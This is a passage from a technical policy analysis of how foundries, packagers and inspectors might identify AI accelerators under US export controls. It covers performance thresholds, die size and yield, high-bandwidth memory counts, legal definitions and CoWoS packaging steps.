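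Raising the threshold would exempt these cards but also some data-centre chips. The A100 as sold has a TPP of 4,992, which is below the minimum bound for the gaming die. The bound for the A100's die would be somewhat higher if the die has spare SMs, but the two bounds would be close enough that the assumed clock speed could determine which was higher. A single threshold could separate the GH100 from the gaming die, but it probably could not separate the A100 from it.

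An upper bound on performance would work better for clearing chips than for identifying those the entry covers. If a die cannot reach a TPP of 1,600 with every block active and a clock faster than that of any current product, no fuse or firmware setting can bring it into the entry. The foundry could clear it without knowing what the designer plans to switch off, as long as the final package contains no other processor. The foundry would still need the design file or an honest statement of how much each block can do.

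### Where testers can measure performance

The first electrical test, on the wafer, can establish which SMs work. It is poorly suited to measuring TPP, because the memory is not yet attached and the probes would have difficulty supplying the 700 watts that a finished H100 can draw. The designer may also not have chosen the final settings, so a die that could run 132 SMs might still become an H20.

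Final testing of the package gives much better evidence. With the designer's programme, testers can read how many SMs are active, run the matrix engines and record the clock. But they often work for the designer or under contract to it, so an inspector would need to trust their records or attend the test. The maker could also loosen a firmware limit after the test.

Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the measurement comes even later, in the independent laboratory test before export. The laboratory must confirm four figures: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, the bandwidth of connections to other devices, and the capacity of memory in the package. The chip's power draw is not one of them. The test must take place in the United States, and the laboratory may not be controlled by a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau can withdraw a laboratory's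 qualification at any time and for any reason.

The rule does not prescribe a test method, and TPP is hard to measure because a benchmark records only the speed that a particular program achieves. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* found that the A100 reached more than 95% of its theoretical peak. The H800 reached only 62.9% on average with an older type of matrix instruction, because full speed requires a newer type. The RTX 4090 exceeded its official peak.

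A low result is the more serious error because it could let a chip above the limit through. If the laboratory tested an unfamiliar chip with instructions that reached only 62.9% of its peak, a TPP of 33,000 would appear to be under the limit of 21,000. A power cap, which an operator can set in software, could also lower the result. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports benchmarks of H100s and H200s at different caps. A laboratory would therefore do better to calculate the peak from the number of active SMs, the rate of each and the highest clock, and use a benchmark as a check.

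Testing only a sample can also miss faster chips, because fuses differ from chip to chip. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment had more active SMs than the exporter declared, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. That is probably acceptable for a shipment of thousands of chips, where a few faster ones would add little computing power. Sampling would be a weaker safeguard if the laboratory tested one batch and the maker later changed the firmware on the rest.

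The test covers only exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of refusal, so a chip packaged in Taiwan would have to be shipped to the United States for testing before it could go to China under the more lenient policy.

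## Die size and process node

A foundry always knows a chip's process node and die area because it needs both to make the wafer, but it may not know how fast the chip will run.

A chip's node is the process the foundry runs to make it. Each process has its own design kit and its own sequence of steps, materials and machine settings, so a customer could not pass off a 3 nm chip to the foundry as a 28 nm chip, though it could lie about what the chip is for.

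The masks and the lithography machine's exposure program determine the outline of every die, and therefore its area, as well as the lanes along which a saw will later cut the wafer. The machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a small rectangle of the wafer, called a field, then moves the wafer and prints the next field. A field can hold one large die, several copies of a small die, or designs from different customers. John (2024) explains in *Stepper Reticle Layout vs Wafer Layout*, a set of slides for users of a university cleanroom, that the program selects which patterns on the mask to print and where on the wafer to put them.

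Inspectors could measure die area themselves, since the lanes between dies are visible on a finished wafer and a ruler is accurate enough. To determine the process node, they would have to either cut open a die and examine its transistors under an electron microscope or rely on the foundry's records.

### The reticle limit

"Reticle" is another word for a mask, and the reticle limit is the largest area a machine can print in one exposure. ASML's product page for the TWINSCAN NXE:3600D, a machine that prints advanced chips, gives this limit as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square mm. The machine lights a strip up to 26 mm wide and sweeps it up to 33 mm, according to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*.

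Designers of AI accelerators make dies close to the reticle limit because a larger die has room for more matrix engines. Nvidia's newest data-centre processor, Rubin, uses two dies that the company calls "reticle limited", with a total of 896 matrix engines.

A larger die also has a longer edge, where designers place the connections to memory and to other chips. A die that fills the exposure field has 118 mm of edge, compared with 40 mm for a square die of 100 square mm. Eight of the small dies would have 320 mm, but much of that edge would carry data between them.

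Data also moves faster within a die than between dies, and much faster than between packages. AMD's newest accelerator has two halves in one package. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026), each half can read its own cache at up to 27 terabytes per second, while the link between the halves carries about 14 and the links to other accelerators carry 3.6 in total. Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange results, so designers try to fit as much of the work as possible into each package.

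### What a large die costs

Large dies waste more of a wafer than small ones because rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 square mm. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a cost model for chips that combine several dies, places the dies on the wafer in a grid and counts those that fit completely. If the outer 3 mm stays empty and the saw lanes have no width, this method gives about 620 dies of 10 by 10 mm or 67 dies of 25 by 32 mm. Fewer than a ninth as many of the large dies fit, although each has only eight times the area.

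Defects usually cost more than the wasted edge. A single speck of dust can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. Graening and colleagues estimate the yield with a standard formula:

Y = (1 + D × A / α)<sup>−α</sup>

Y is the share of dies without a fatal defect, D is the number of defects per square centimeter, and A is the area in which a defect would be fatal. α describes how much defects cluster. A low value means more clustering, which leaves more dies without defects.

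For 3 nm chips, Graening and colleagues treat 70% of the die as vulnerable to defects. An 800 square mm die then has 5.6 square cm of vulnerable area. With 0.1 defects per square cm and an assumed α of 2, the yield is (1 + 0.28)<sup>−2</sup>, or 61%.

| | 100 square mm die | 800 square mm die |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dies per wafer | 620 | 67 |
| Yield at 0.1 defects per square cm | 93% | 61% |
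| Working dies per wafer | about 580 | about 41 |
| Yield at 0.5 defects per square cm | 72% | 17% |
| Working dies per wafer | about 450 | about 12 |

Graening and colleagues use the higher density, which they consider good for a mature process. The lower density fits the evidence on accelerators better. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the yield of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, is likely 60–80%. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip production, writes that each wafer produces dozens of usable accelerator dies.

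These yields count only perfect dies, but makers can also sell many imperfect ones. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) separates the baseline yield from the "effective yield under redundancy", which includes dies that work because they have spare circuits. Suppose half of the vulnerable area in the 800 square mm die is identical compute blocks, with enough spares to replace any that fail. Only defects in the other half are then fatal, and the yield at the lower defect density rises from 61% to 77%. Making a die larger can therefore cost less if it has hundreds of identical blocks than if every part does a different job.

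Graening and colleagues price 3 nm silicon at $0.29 per square mm, or about $20,500 per wafer. At the lower defect density, without spares, a working 800 square mm die costs about $500, while eight working dies of 100 square mm cost about $280 in total. A maker of cheap chips could not afford the extra $220 or so, but it is less than 1% of the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025.

A designer who looked only at cost would still choose small dies. When Graening and colleagues modelled an 800 square mm processor split into 4 to 64 equal dies, the cheapest arrangement at 3 nm was nine dies of about 88 square mm. Their model leaves out speed and power use, which are the main reasons to build one large die. A die near the reticle limit is therefore fairly good evidence that its designer put performance ahead of cost, though designers of a few other kinds of chip do the same.

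### Dies in current accelerators

Makers are often more open about transistor counts than die areas. Epoch AI relies on die size estimates from public specifications, analysts and press reports. The table lists accelerators from 2025 and 2026, with dashes for missing figures.

| Accelerator | Process of compute dies | Compute dies | Area of each (square mm) | Transistors in package (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
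| Nvidia B300 (2025) | TSMC 4 nm | 2 | Near the reticle limit | 208 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | TSMC 3 nm | 2 | About 800 (estimate) | 336 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | TSMC 3 nm | 8 | 110 | 185 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | TSMC 2 nm | 8 | — | 320 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | — | 2 | About 430 (rough estimate) | — |

The most reliable die area is the MI355X's, which *ISSCC 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports from an AMD engineer's conference talk on the chip in February 2026. *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) gives the MI355X's transistor count, and *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* (Tom's Hardware) gives the MI455X's process node and transistor count.

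Wccftech gives the B300's process and transistor count, and Glenn Lockwood's online notes describe both Blackwell and Rubin as pairs of reticle-sized dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) estimates the size of Rubin's dies, and the transistor count supports that estimate. At the estimated density of TSMC's N3E process, 216 million transistors per square mm, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would fill 1,556 square mm, or 778 square mm per die.

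The die size of Google's Ironwood is much less certain. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) describes the chip as the first of Google's TPUs (its own line of accelerators) with two compute dies. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* estimated from a photograph that the two dies together slightly exceed the reticle limit, which would make each about 430 square mm. The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* puts Google's processors at about 800 square mm, possibly counting both dies. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the move to two dies made the chip more cost-effective to manufacture.

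Comparable figures for Amazon and Huawei are scarcer. *The Fab*, an online book, lists Amazon's Trainium3 as made on TSMC's 3 nm process. IFP reports that every known teardown of Huawei's AI chips has found processor dies from TSMC. TSMC knew the area and node of each of those dies when it made them, but they still ended up in Huawei's products, because a marker helps only if someone has decided beforehand what to do about a die that shows it.

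None of the processes in the table is specific to AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025) predicted that the 3 nm family would supply most new advanced processors for consumer devices, including iPhones and Macs. Accelerators also do not always use the newest process. Nvidia used a 4 nm process for the B300 in 2025, more than two years after TSMC began mass production at 3 nm. A rule that flagged only chips made on the newest processes would therefore have missed the B300 and flagged phone processors.

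### Large designs in small dies

A rule that flagged every die above 600 square mm would catch Nvidia's processors but miss AMD's. The compute die in AMD's MI355X is 110 square mm, about the size of a phone processor, and is made with the same family of processes. A foundry worker would have no reason to connect the wafer with AI based on area and node alone.

AMD's MI355X is a powerful accelerator despite its small dies, which AMD chose for reasons other than avoiding detection. AMD reported that it finished one training benchmark about 10% faster than Nvidia's GB200, although AMD's run used 4-bit numbers and Nvidia's used 8-bit ones. The MI355X can perform 2.5 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 40,000. Each of its eight compute dies contributes about 5,000 at its theoretical peak, so even a single die exceeds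 the 4,800 threshold for the stricter tier of US export controls.

Designers also fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre with every generation. A die would need about 795 square mm to reach a TPP of 4,800 at the A100's performance density, but only about 250 at the H100's. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 17.5 million billion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 140,000 on roughly 1,600 square mm of silicon. At that density, a die would need only about 55 square mm to reach 4,800. An area threshold based on the A100's density would now be far too high, and one based on Rubin's would also flag phone processors. At Rubin's density, a foundry using area alone to rule out a TPP of 1,600 could clear only dies smaller than about 18 square mm.

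Adding up the area of every die in the package corrects much of the error. The MI355X's eight compute dies total 880 square mm, slightly more than the reticle limit of 858, and its two input/output dies add to that. The estimated total for Ironwood is also just over the limit. Transistor counts for whole packages are closer still. The MI455X, with eight compute dies, and Rubin, with two, differ by only 5%. US rules use this measure in the form of a legal estimate of the transistor count.

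A product's total die area is usually set only at packaging, because nothing on a wafer shows how many of its dies will go into one product. IFP describes a proposed Nvidia chip for China, the B30A, that would reportedly have one compute die instead of the B300's two. The same wafers could supply both products, even though the B30A would use half as much compute silicon.

A product can also combine dies from several production lines. The MI455X has eight compute dies on a 2 nm process, and two cache dies and two input/output dies on a 3 nm process. A foundry making all of these dies for one customer might guess the design from their ratio in the order, which would include four compute dies for every cache die. To hide the design, a customer could split the order between foundries or place it through different companies.

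Even at packaging, the inspector has to count every layer of silicon. AMD stacks the MI455X's compute dies on top of its cache dies, so measuring the package from above would miss the cache dies. Designers are likely to use such stacking more.

### Stitched dies and wafer-scale processors

The reticle limit will soon be lower for some chips. ASML's newest machines, called High NA, print finer details but expose only half as much area at once. *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) gives the new field as 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square mm. To print an 800 square mm die, such a machine would have to stitch together two exposures, aligned precisely enough for their circuits to connect.

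In September 2026, ASML (2026) announced a plan with TSMC to replace the industry's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, which would remove the need for stitching. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and be ready for production by 2033, but TSMC intends to use High NA machines in volume from 2030. For about three years, designers on those processes may have to choose between stitching and dies of no more than 429 square mm. If they choose smaller dies, as Google already seems to have done to cut costs, a die-size threshold near today's limit will miss more accelerators.

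Stitching also makes it possible to leave the wafer uncut. Wiring crosses the lanes where a saw would normally cut and joins the fields into one die. Cerebras, an American company, sells such AI processors. A block of 8 by 6 full fields, about 41,000 square mm, fits on a 300 mm wafer and has 82 boundaries between neighbouring fields. In the model by Graening and colleagues, the wiring has to connect across every boundary. If each boundary connected 99% of the time, only 44% of wafers would have no bad join, while a rate of 99.9% would raise the share to 92%.

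Such a die would also contain about 29 fatal defects on average, even at a density of 0.1 defects per square cm. It can work only if the processor routes data around the damaged parts, which in practice requires very many identical blocks. That design suits the arithmetic of AI models and few other uses.

Wafer-scale processors are probably the easiest accelerators for a foundry to recognise, since hardly any other product has wiring across its saw lanes. However, a rule that counted dies would count a 41,000 square mm processor as one die, although it has as much silicon as about 50 dies of 800 square mm.

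## High-bandwidth memory as a marker

A designer can split an accelerator's arithmetic across many small dies, as AMD does, but each die still needs fast access to data. That data usually comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in separate stacks that anyone on the packaging line can count.

HBM stores data in the same kind of cell as DRAM, the main working memory of ordinary computers, but its dies connect differently to each other and to the processor. A memory maker stacks up to 16 DRAM dies on a base die and joins them with through-silicon vias, vertical wires that pass through the silicon. The packager then places the stack on an interposer, within a few millimetres of the processor. Every generation up to HBM3E, introduced in 2023, has 1,024 data connections per stack, and HBM4 has 2,048, compared with 64 for a standard memory module. *Challenges and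 Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists an HBM3E stack at up to 1,254 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a common server memory module at 51 GB/s.

### Why arithmetic waits for data

Whether a chip needs that much bandwidth depends on how often it can reuse each piece of data. *XQuant* (2025), a paper on running language models with less memory traffic, measures this as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. A chip's balance point is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. If a program's intensity is below the balance point, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) gives the H100's balance point as about 295 operations per byte, based on a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth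 of 3,350 GB/s.

Multiplying two large matrices easily exceeds that figure. If both are n by n and hold 16-bit numbers, the chip performs 2n<sup>3</sup> operations and moves at least 6n<sup>2</sup> bytes, because it reads two matrices and writes one at two bytes per number. The intensity is therefore n/3, or about 1,365 operations per byte when n is 4,096. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes 2n<sup>2</sup> operations and moves about 2n<sup>2</sup> bytes, which is only one operation per byte. An H100 doing only this would use about 0.3% of its peak speed.

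Language models need both kinds of multiplication. During training and when reading a user's prompt, they process many tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so they multiply matrices by matrices. When they write an answer, a phase called decode, they produce one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's numbers from memory again for each token.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, fills 140 gigabytes, which just fits in the 141 that NVIDIA lists for the H200. Generating one token requires reading the whole model once, which takes 29 milliseconds at the H200's bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The arithmetic for that token takes about 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed, so the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. With one ordinary memory module in place of the HBM, each token would take 2.7 seconds.

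Operators reduce the waiting by answering many users together, since the chip can then use each number it reads for all of them. But serving 100 users at once raises the intensity only to about 100, less than half the H200's balance point, and each user's conversation adds data that the chip can't reuse for the others. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* predicts that models that reason at length before answering will make memory even more important, because they generate more tokens per query.

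A designer could in principle match HBM's bandwidth with ordinary memory. Matching an H200 would take 94 of the server modules that Ma and Patterson list, and they would draw more than 1,100 watts. The same number of modules of LPDDR5, a type of memory designed for phones, would draw about 280 watts. HBM would draw roughly 120 watts, based on their figures for a stack of HBM4.

### Signs on the production line

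The first sign of HBM is in the processor's layout. For each HBM stack, the processor needs a PHY, the circuit block that drives the connection, at the edge of a die. In current designs, a memory controller sits next to it. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) models the PHY for one HBM4 stack as a block 8 mm long and 2.5 mm deep. If each of the two processor dies in Nvidia's Rubin connects to four of the package's eight stacks, the PHYs would take up about 32 mm of each die's edge, more than a quarter of the total, and a tenth of its area. A specialist with the layout file would easily find blocks this large.

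The number of PHYs on a die shows only the maximum number of stacks it can use. The H100 and H200 share a die, but IFP counts five stacks in the H100 and six in the H200. The die must therefore have at least six PHYs, and the H100 must leave at least one unused. The PHYs may also be on a different die from the arithmetic units. AMD puts them on the input/output dies of its MI355X, so a foundry that looked for them on compute-die wafers would find none.

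A second sign is visible on a finished wafer, without the layout file. The wiring hides the transistors, but the contacts are on the surface, and HBM needs contacts that are unusually close together. *HexaMesh* (2022) gives a spacing of 30–60 micrometres for the microbumps that join a die to an interposer, compared with 150–200 for the bumps that join a die to an ordinary package base. At 45 micrometres, 1,024 data contacts fit in about 2 square mm, but at 150 they would need about 23, not counting contacts for power or commands. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) excluded ordinary packages from its cost comparison of ways to attach HBM because their bumps were too far apart for the interface to fit.

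An inspector with a microscope could look for dense, repeated fields of contacts along the edges of each die. These fields usually sit opposite the memory stacks, because the wires between them have to be short. On *Occamy* (2025), a research processor with two HBM2E stacks, the wires are less than 4.9 mm long. Dense contacts alone are weaker evidence of high-bandwidth memory, since designers also use them to connect processor dies to one another.

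Memory makers can see HBM demand before packaging starts. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of HBM wafer production. Their records list how many stacks of each generation a customer bought, and the number of stacks limits how many accelerators that customer can build. A million stacks are enough for 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, or about 167,000 with six.

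An inspector would need records of HBM sales specifically, because Samsung sells so many other products that ranking its customers by total spending is a poor guide to who is building accelerators. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Yet Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half of that year, according to *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* (Wang, 2026).

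Stockpiles also weaken the link between orders and production. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks from Samsung before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million in the final month. At eight stacks each, that is enough for about 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C accelerators. An observer could tell from the orders that someone planned to build accelerators on a large scale, but not when or where.

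The most direct sign is the number of memory stacks, which a worker can count during packaging. The main source of error is blank silicon, which a packager may use to fill an empty position and keep the package flat. It can look like a stack from above, but an X-ray would show that it has no vias.

### Calculating bandwidth from the package

The bandwidth of a package follows from the number of stacks and the speed of their connections:

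Bandwidth in GB/s = width in bits × rate per pin in gigabits per second / 8 × number of stacks

The 8 converts bits to bytes. For the H200:

1,024 × 6.25 / 8 × 6 = 4,800 GB/s

Nvidia publishes the total bandwidth, from which the data rate of 6.25 gigabits per second per pin can be calculated. An inspector who sees the package would know the number of stacks and the interface width, which is the same for every stack up to HBM3E. The purchase order lists the generation, and the maker's markings on the stack may also identify it. The inspector can't see the data rate, but each generation has a maximum rate, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on the total bandwidth.

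The table compares this ceiling with the actual bandwidth, where it is known. The maximum rates come from Ma and Patterson. The figures for the Ascend 910C are less certain. IFP writes that the H200 has 50% more bandwidth than the 910C, which puts the 910C at about 3,200 GB/s. With eight stacks, each would supply about 400 GB/s, which is consistent with HBM2E.

| Accelerator | Stacks | Generation | Ceiling (GB/s) | Actual (GB/s) |
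|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | HBM2 | 1,228 | — |
| Nvidia A100 | 5 | HBM2E | 2,305 | — |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | HBM3 | 4,095 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | HBM3E | 7,524 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B100 | 8 | HBM3E | 10,032 | — |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | HBM2E (inferred) | 3,688 | about 3,200 |

The number of stacks alone would be misleading, since the 910C has two more than the H200 but a third less bandwidth. The memory's generation matters just as much. In 2023 Micron said that four of its newest stacks could together supply 4.8 terabytes per second, according to AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory*. The H200 gets the same bandwidth from six stacks.

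An inspector can calculate a ceiling on memory bandwidth from a count of the memory stacks and a purchase record, whereas even an upper bound on total processing performance (TPP) requires a design file or a die photograph and an assumed clock speed. No firmware setting can raise the bandwidth above the ceiling if the inspector calculates it from the fastest rate any maker sells, which can be well above the industry standard. The standard rate for HBM4 is 8 gigabits per second per pin, but Yogananda and Li cite a recent stack that reaches 13.

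Counting a package's memory stacks gives a ceiling on its bandwidth, which can show that the package is within a limit but not that it exceeds one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limit for case-by-case review of exports to China at 6,500 GB/s. Five HBM3E stacks could reach at most 6,270 GB/s, so an inspector could clear a package with five by counting them. The H200 has six, which could reach 7,524 GB/s, so the inspector could not clear it this way, although the Bureau names it as an example of a chip that qualifies. Someone would have to test the chip or rely on Nvidia's figure.

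The legal limit also includes memory outside the package, which a board maker adds later. A package with five HBM3E stacks would be only 230 GB/s below the limit, and graphics memory attached through a second connection on the processor could use up that margin. To clear the chip, the inspector would also have to confirm that the processor has no such connection.

### Legal definitions of HBM and advanced DRAM

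US law controls HBM itself as well as the chips that contain it. Paragraph c of entry 3A090, as the Bureau of Industry and Security published it in February 2025, covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square mm. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by the area it covers, or by the area of the package if the stack is in one. The rule applies whether or not the memory follows the industry standard, and whatever its maker calls it.

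Part of this test is physical, because anyone can measure the area of a stack. Bandwidth is a performance figure, but the threshold is low enough that an approximate value is usually enough. An HBM3E stack at full speed would fail the test only if it covered at least 627 square mm, as much as a large processor. One of the LPDDR5 modules that Ma and Patterson list, with a bandwidth of 51 GB/s, would have to be smaller than about 26 square mm to pass. The test therefore separates HBM from ordinary DRAM very well.

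A stack can lose its status as a controlled item once a packager attaches it to a processor. The control paragraph excludes packages that combine HBM with logic if their "dominant function" is processing, because the paragraphs on TPP are meant to cover those. A stack's base die does not count as such a processor, so the logic it contains does not exempt the stack.

The exclusion created an opportunity for smuggling. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025 several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung's HBM to very simple processors, whose performance was too low for the export controls to apply. Buyers in China could then remove the memory and use it in real accelerators. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, inferred that this trade had stopped from the companies' revenues returning to normal, which is only indirect evidence. An inspector who treated HBM as a marker would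 have misidentified these packages as accelerators, but would have stopped a shipment of memory that could be used in real ones.

Some older HBM can still go to China legally. The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows exports without an individual licence if the memory's bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square mm and it goes straight to the packager. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 3.3 as the threshold for the whole control, although the control starts at 2. According to an analysis that CSIS cites, HBM2 from 2016 falls below 3.3 and every later generation exceeds it.

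Under the exception, a packager headquartered outside the United States and certain friendly countries must return the finished chips to the memory exporter, who checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter must find out why before shipping the chips onward. In a delivery of 10,000 stacks, up to 100 could go missing without the exporter having to investigate, enough for 12 accelerators with eight stacks each.

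Packaging losses complicate this count. When a package fails its tests, working memory stacks may be lost with it. In its estimate of Chinese production, AI Frontiers assumes that only 70% of packaged AI chips work. At that rate, 30% of the stacks would be missing from the finished chips, and the exporter would have to establish whether they had been scrapped or used in someone else's product.

Another definition covers the DRAM dies. The Bureau restricts goods going to plants that make "advanced-node" chips, and since January 2025 a DRAM chip has counted as advanced if it meets any one of three conditions:

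- a memory cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres
- a memory density above 0.20 gigabits per square mm
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die

The first two conditions are closely related. Each cell stores one bit, so cells of 0.0026 square micrometres could hold about 0.38 gigabits per square millimetre if they covered the whole die. The limit is lower, at 0.20, because other circuits take up roughly half the die.

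A month earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had used an industry roadmap to set the limits at 0.0019 square micrometres and 0.288 gigabits. It changed them because the roadmap described a theoretical model that real factories did not follow. Jeongdong Choe of TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, measured cell areas of 0.0023 and 0.0024 square micrometres in one generation of DRAM from Samsung and Micron. Those cells were too large for the old limit to cover, but the new limit covers them.

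The same measurements make the test a poor marker for HBM, because makers use such cells in memory for ordinary computers and phones, and meeting one condition is enough to pass. The Bureau also calculates a stack's density by dividing its total capacity by the area it covers, so a stack of eight dies with 0.1 gigabits per square mm each would count as 0.8. Only the number of vias is closely tied to stacking, because most DRAM dies have nothing on top of them and need no vias.

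### Accelerators without HBM

SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* states that all leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM, and AI Frontiers writes that every major AI chip maker uses it. An inspector who relied on HBM as a marker would therefore miss few of today's most powerful accelerators. Those without HBM use one of three substitutes.

Some designers keep the data on the processor in SRAM, a faster memory built from the same transistors as the logic. Groq filled dies near the reticle limit with it, and Cerebras filled whole wafers. SRAM takes much more silicon per bit than DRAM, and Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew it, so both companies had to add external DRAM. The external DRAM brings back a visible memory connection, though not necessarily HBM.

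These designs can be far above the legal thresholds. A wafer-scale processor of 41,000 square mm would have a TPP under 4,800 only if its performance density were below 0.12, about a fiftieth of that of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Inspectors would recognise such a processor anyway, but they could easily miss a Groq chip at packaging because it looks like any other large die.

Graphics memory, or GDDR, is a more common substitute. It consists of separate chips that a board maker places around the finished package, so the packaging line handles only a processor. Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 use it, as does the L40S, a data-centre card that Nvidia has sold with the same die. The L40S has a TPP of about 5,900 and falls in the strictest tier of the US controls, so its lack of HBM makes it a clear false negative.

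The third substitute is LPDDR, which offers more capacity per dollar than HBM but less bandwidth. Ninety-four of the modules Ma and Patterson list would match an H200's bandwidth and hold about 1,500 gigabytes, more than ten times its capacity. A dozen would still exceed the H200's capacity but provide only an eighth of its bandwidth, so the chip could hold a large model but would generate output slowly.

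These exceptions probably make up a small share of accelerators by computing power, but their share is hard to establish because makers seldom publish how many units of each model they ship.

A designer who wanted to evade inspection could avoid HBM, which would slow training less than it would slow answering users. If the H100's processor had 1,000 GB/s of graphics memory bandwidth, roughly what a fast gaming card has, its balance point would rise from 295 to 989 operations per byte. The chip could still multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices at full speed, because that involves 1,365 operations per byte, but decode would be more than three times slower. Other steps in training reuse data less and would also slow down. The chip would hold less of the model, so the buyer would need more chips and faster links between them. A government that wanted to train a model in secret might well accept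 these drawbacks, so HBM is a better marker for commercial accelerators than for chips designed to evade inspection.

### How much HBM goes into accelerators

The false positive rate depends on how much HBM goes into other products. Market figures usually break down HBM revenue by maker rather than by what buyers build with it. The share that goes into AI accelerators is probably very high, but the evidence for this is indirect.

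Cost is the best reason to treat HBM as a marker of AI accelerators. AI Frontiers puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, and CSIS reports a similar estimate for Nvidia's chips. Ma and Patterson find that HBM became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM became cheaper over a similar period. Few products other than accelerators earn enough to justify this expense. The marker would have been much weaker a decade ago, since the first product with HBM was a gaming chip that AMD released in 2015.

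Even if most HBM stacks went into AI accelerators, an inspector who flagged every package with HBM would misidentify some chips. Other chips tend to use fewer stacks each, so their share of packages is larger than their share of stacks. Suppose 95% of stacks went into accelerators with eight each and 5% into other chips with two each. Every 1,000 stacks would then supply about 119 accelerators and 25 other chips, so about 17% of the flagged packages would not be accelerators.

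Counting the stacks would remove most of these errors in the example, but a rule that ignored packages with fewer than four would encourage designers to build accelerators with three. Combining the count with other markers would be safer. Occamy has two stacks of HBM2E but performs only 768 billion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 49. HBM can also be used to identify chips that the legal measure misses, such as Nvidia's H20, which would still be easy to spot on a packaging line.

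### HBM made in China

Inspectors may have no access to the order books of memory makers in China. The main one is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In February 2026, AI Frontiers described CXMT as producing HBM comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016 and developing HBM3, which would put it three to four years behind the leaders. Huawei still relied mostly on HBM it had stockpiled from Samsung.

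AI Frontiers guesses that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators roughly as powerful as an H100. That result is correct only if each "die" is a complete stack. With eight stacks per accelerator and 70% of packages working, 7 million stacks would make 612,500 accelerators. If the 7 million were single memory dies, with eight in each stack, they would make only about 77,000.

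## Interposers, bridges and high-speed links

An ordinary chip package has no room for the wires that connect an HBM stack to the processor. Most chips sit on a package substrate, a small board of plastic and copper in which neighbouring wires are typically 20–30 micrometres apart. One HBM4 stack needs 2,048 data wires, which have to leave the processor along about 8 mm of its edge, the length of the PHY that Yogananda and Li modelled. At 25 micrometres per wire, one substrate layer would hold 320 of them, so the data wires alone would take seven layers. The substrate also couldn't match the close spacing of the contacts on the die.

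Designers therefore put finer wiring between the chips and the substrate. An interposer lies under all the chips in the package, while a bridge is a small piece of silicon under the edges of two neighbouring chips.

### How TSMC builds a CoWoS package

TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* describes CoWoS as a "chip-last" process, which means that TSMC finishes the interposer before it attaches any chips. The version with a silicon interposer goes through roughly these steps:

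1. TSMC makes many interposers on one silicon wafer. It etches deep holes, fills them with copper and prints fine wiring on top. A basic interposer has no transistors, so an old process will do, often 65 nm according to AnandTech's *3DFabric*.
2. Machines place processor dies and finished HBM stacks face down on the wafer and solder their contacts to it.
3. Workers fill the gaps with resin and grind the top flat.
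4. They grind the back of the wafer until the copper columns appear, then add larger solder bumps there.
5. A saw cuts the wafer into separate assemblies.
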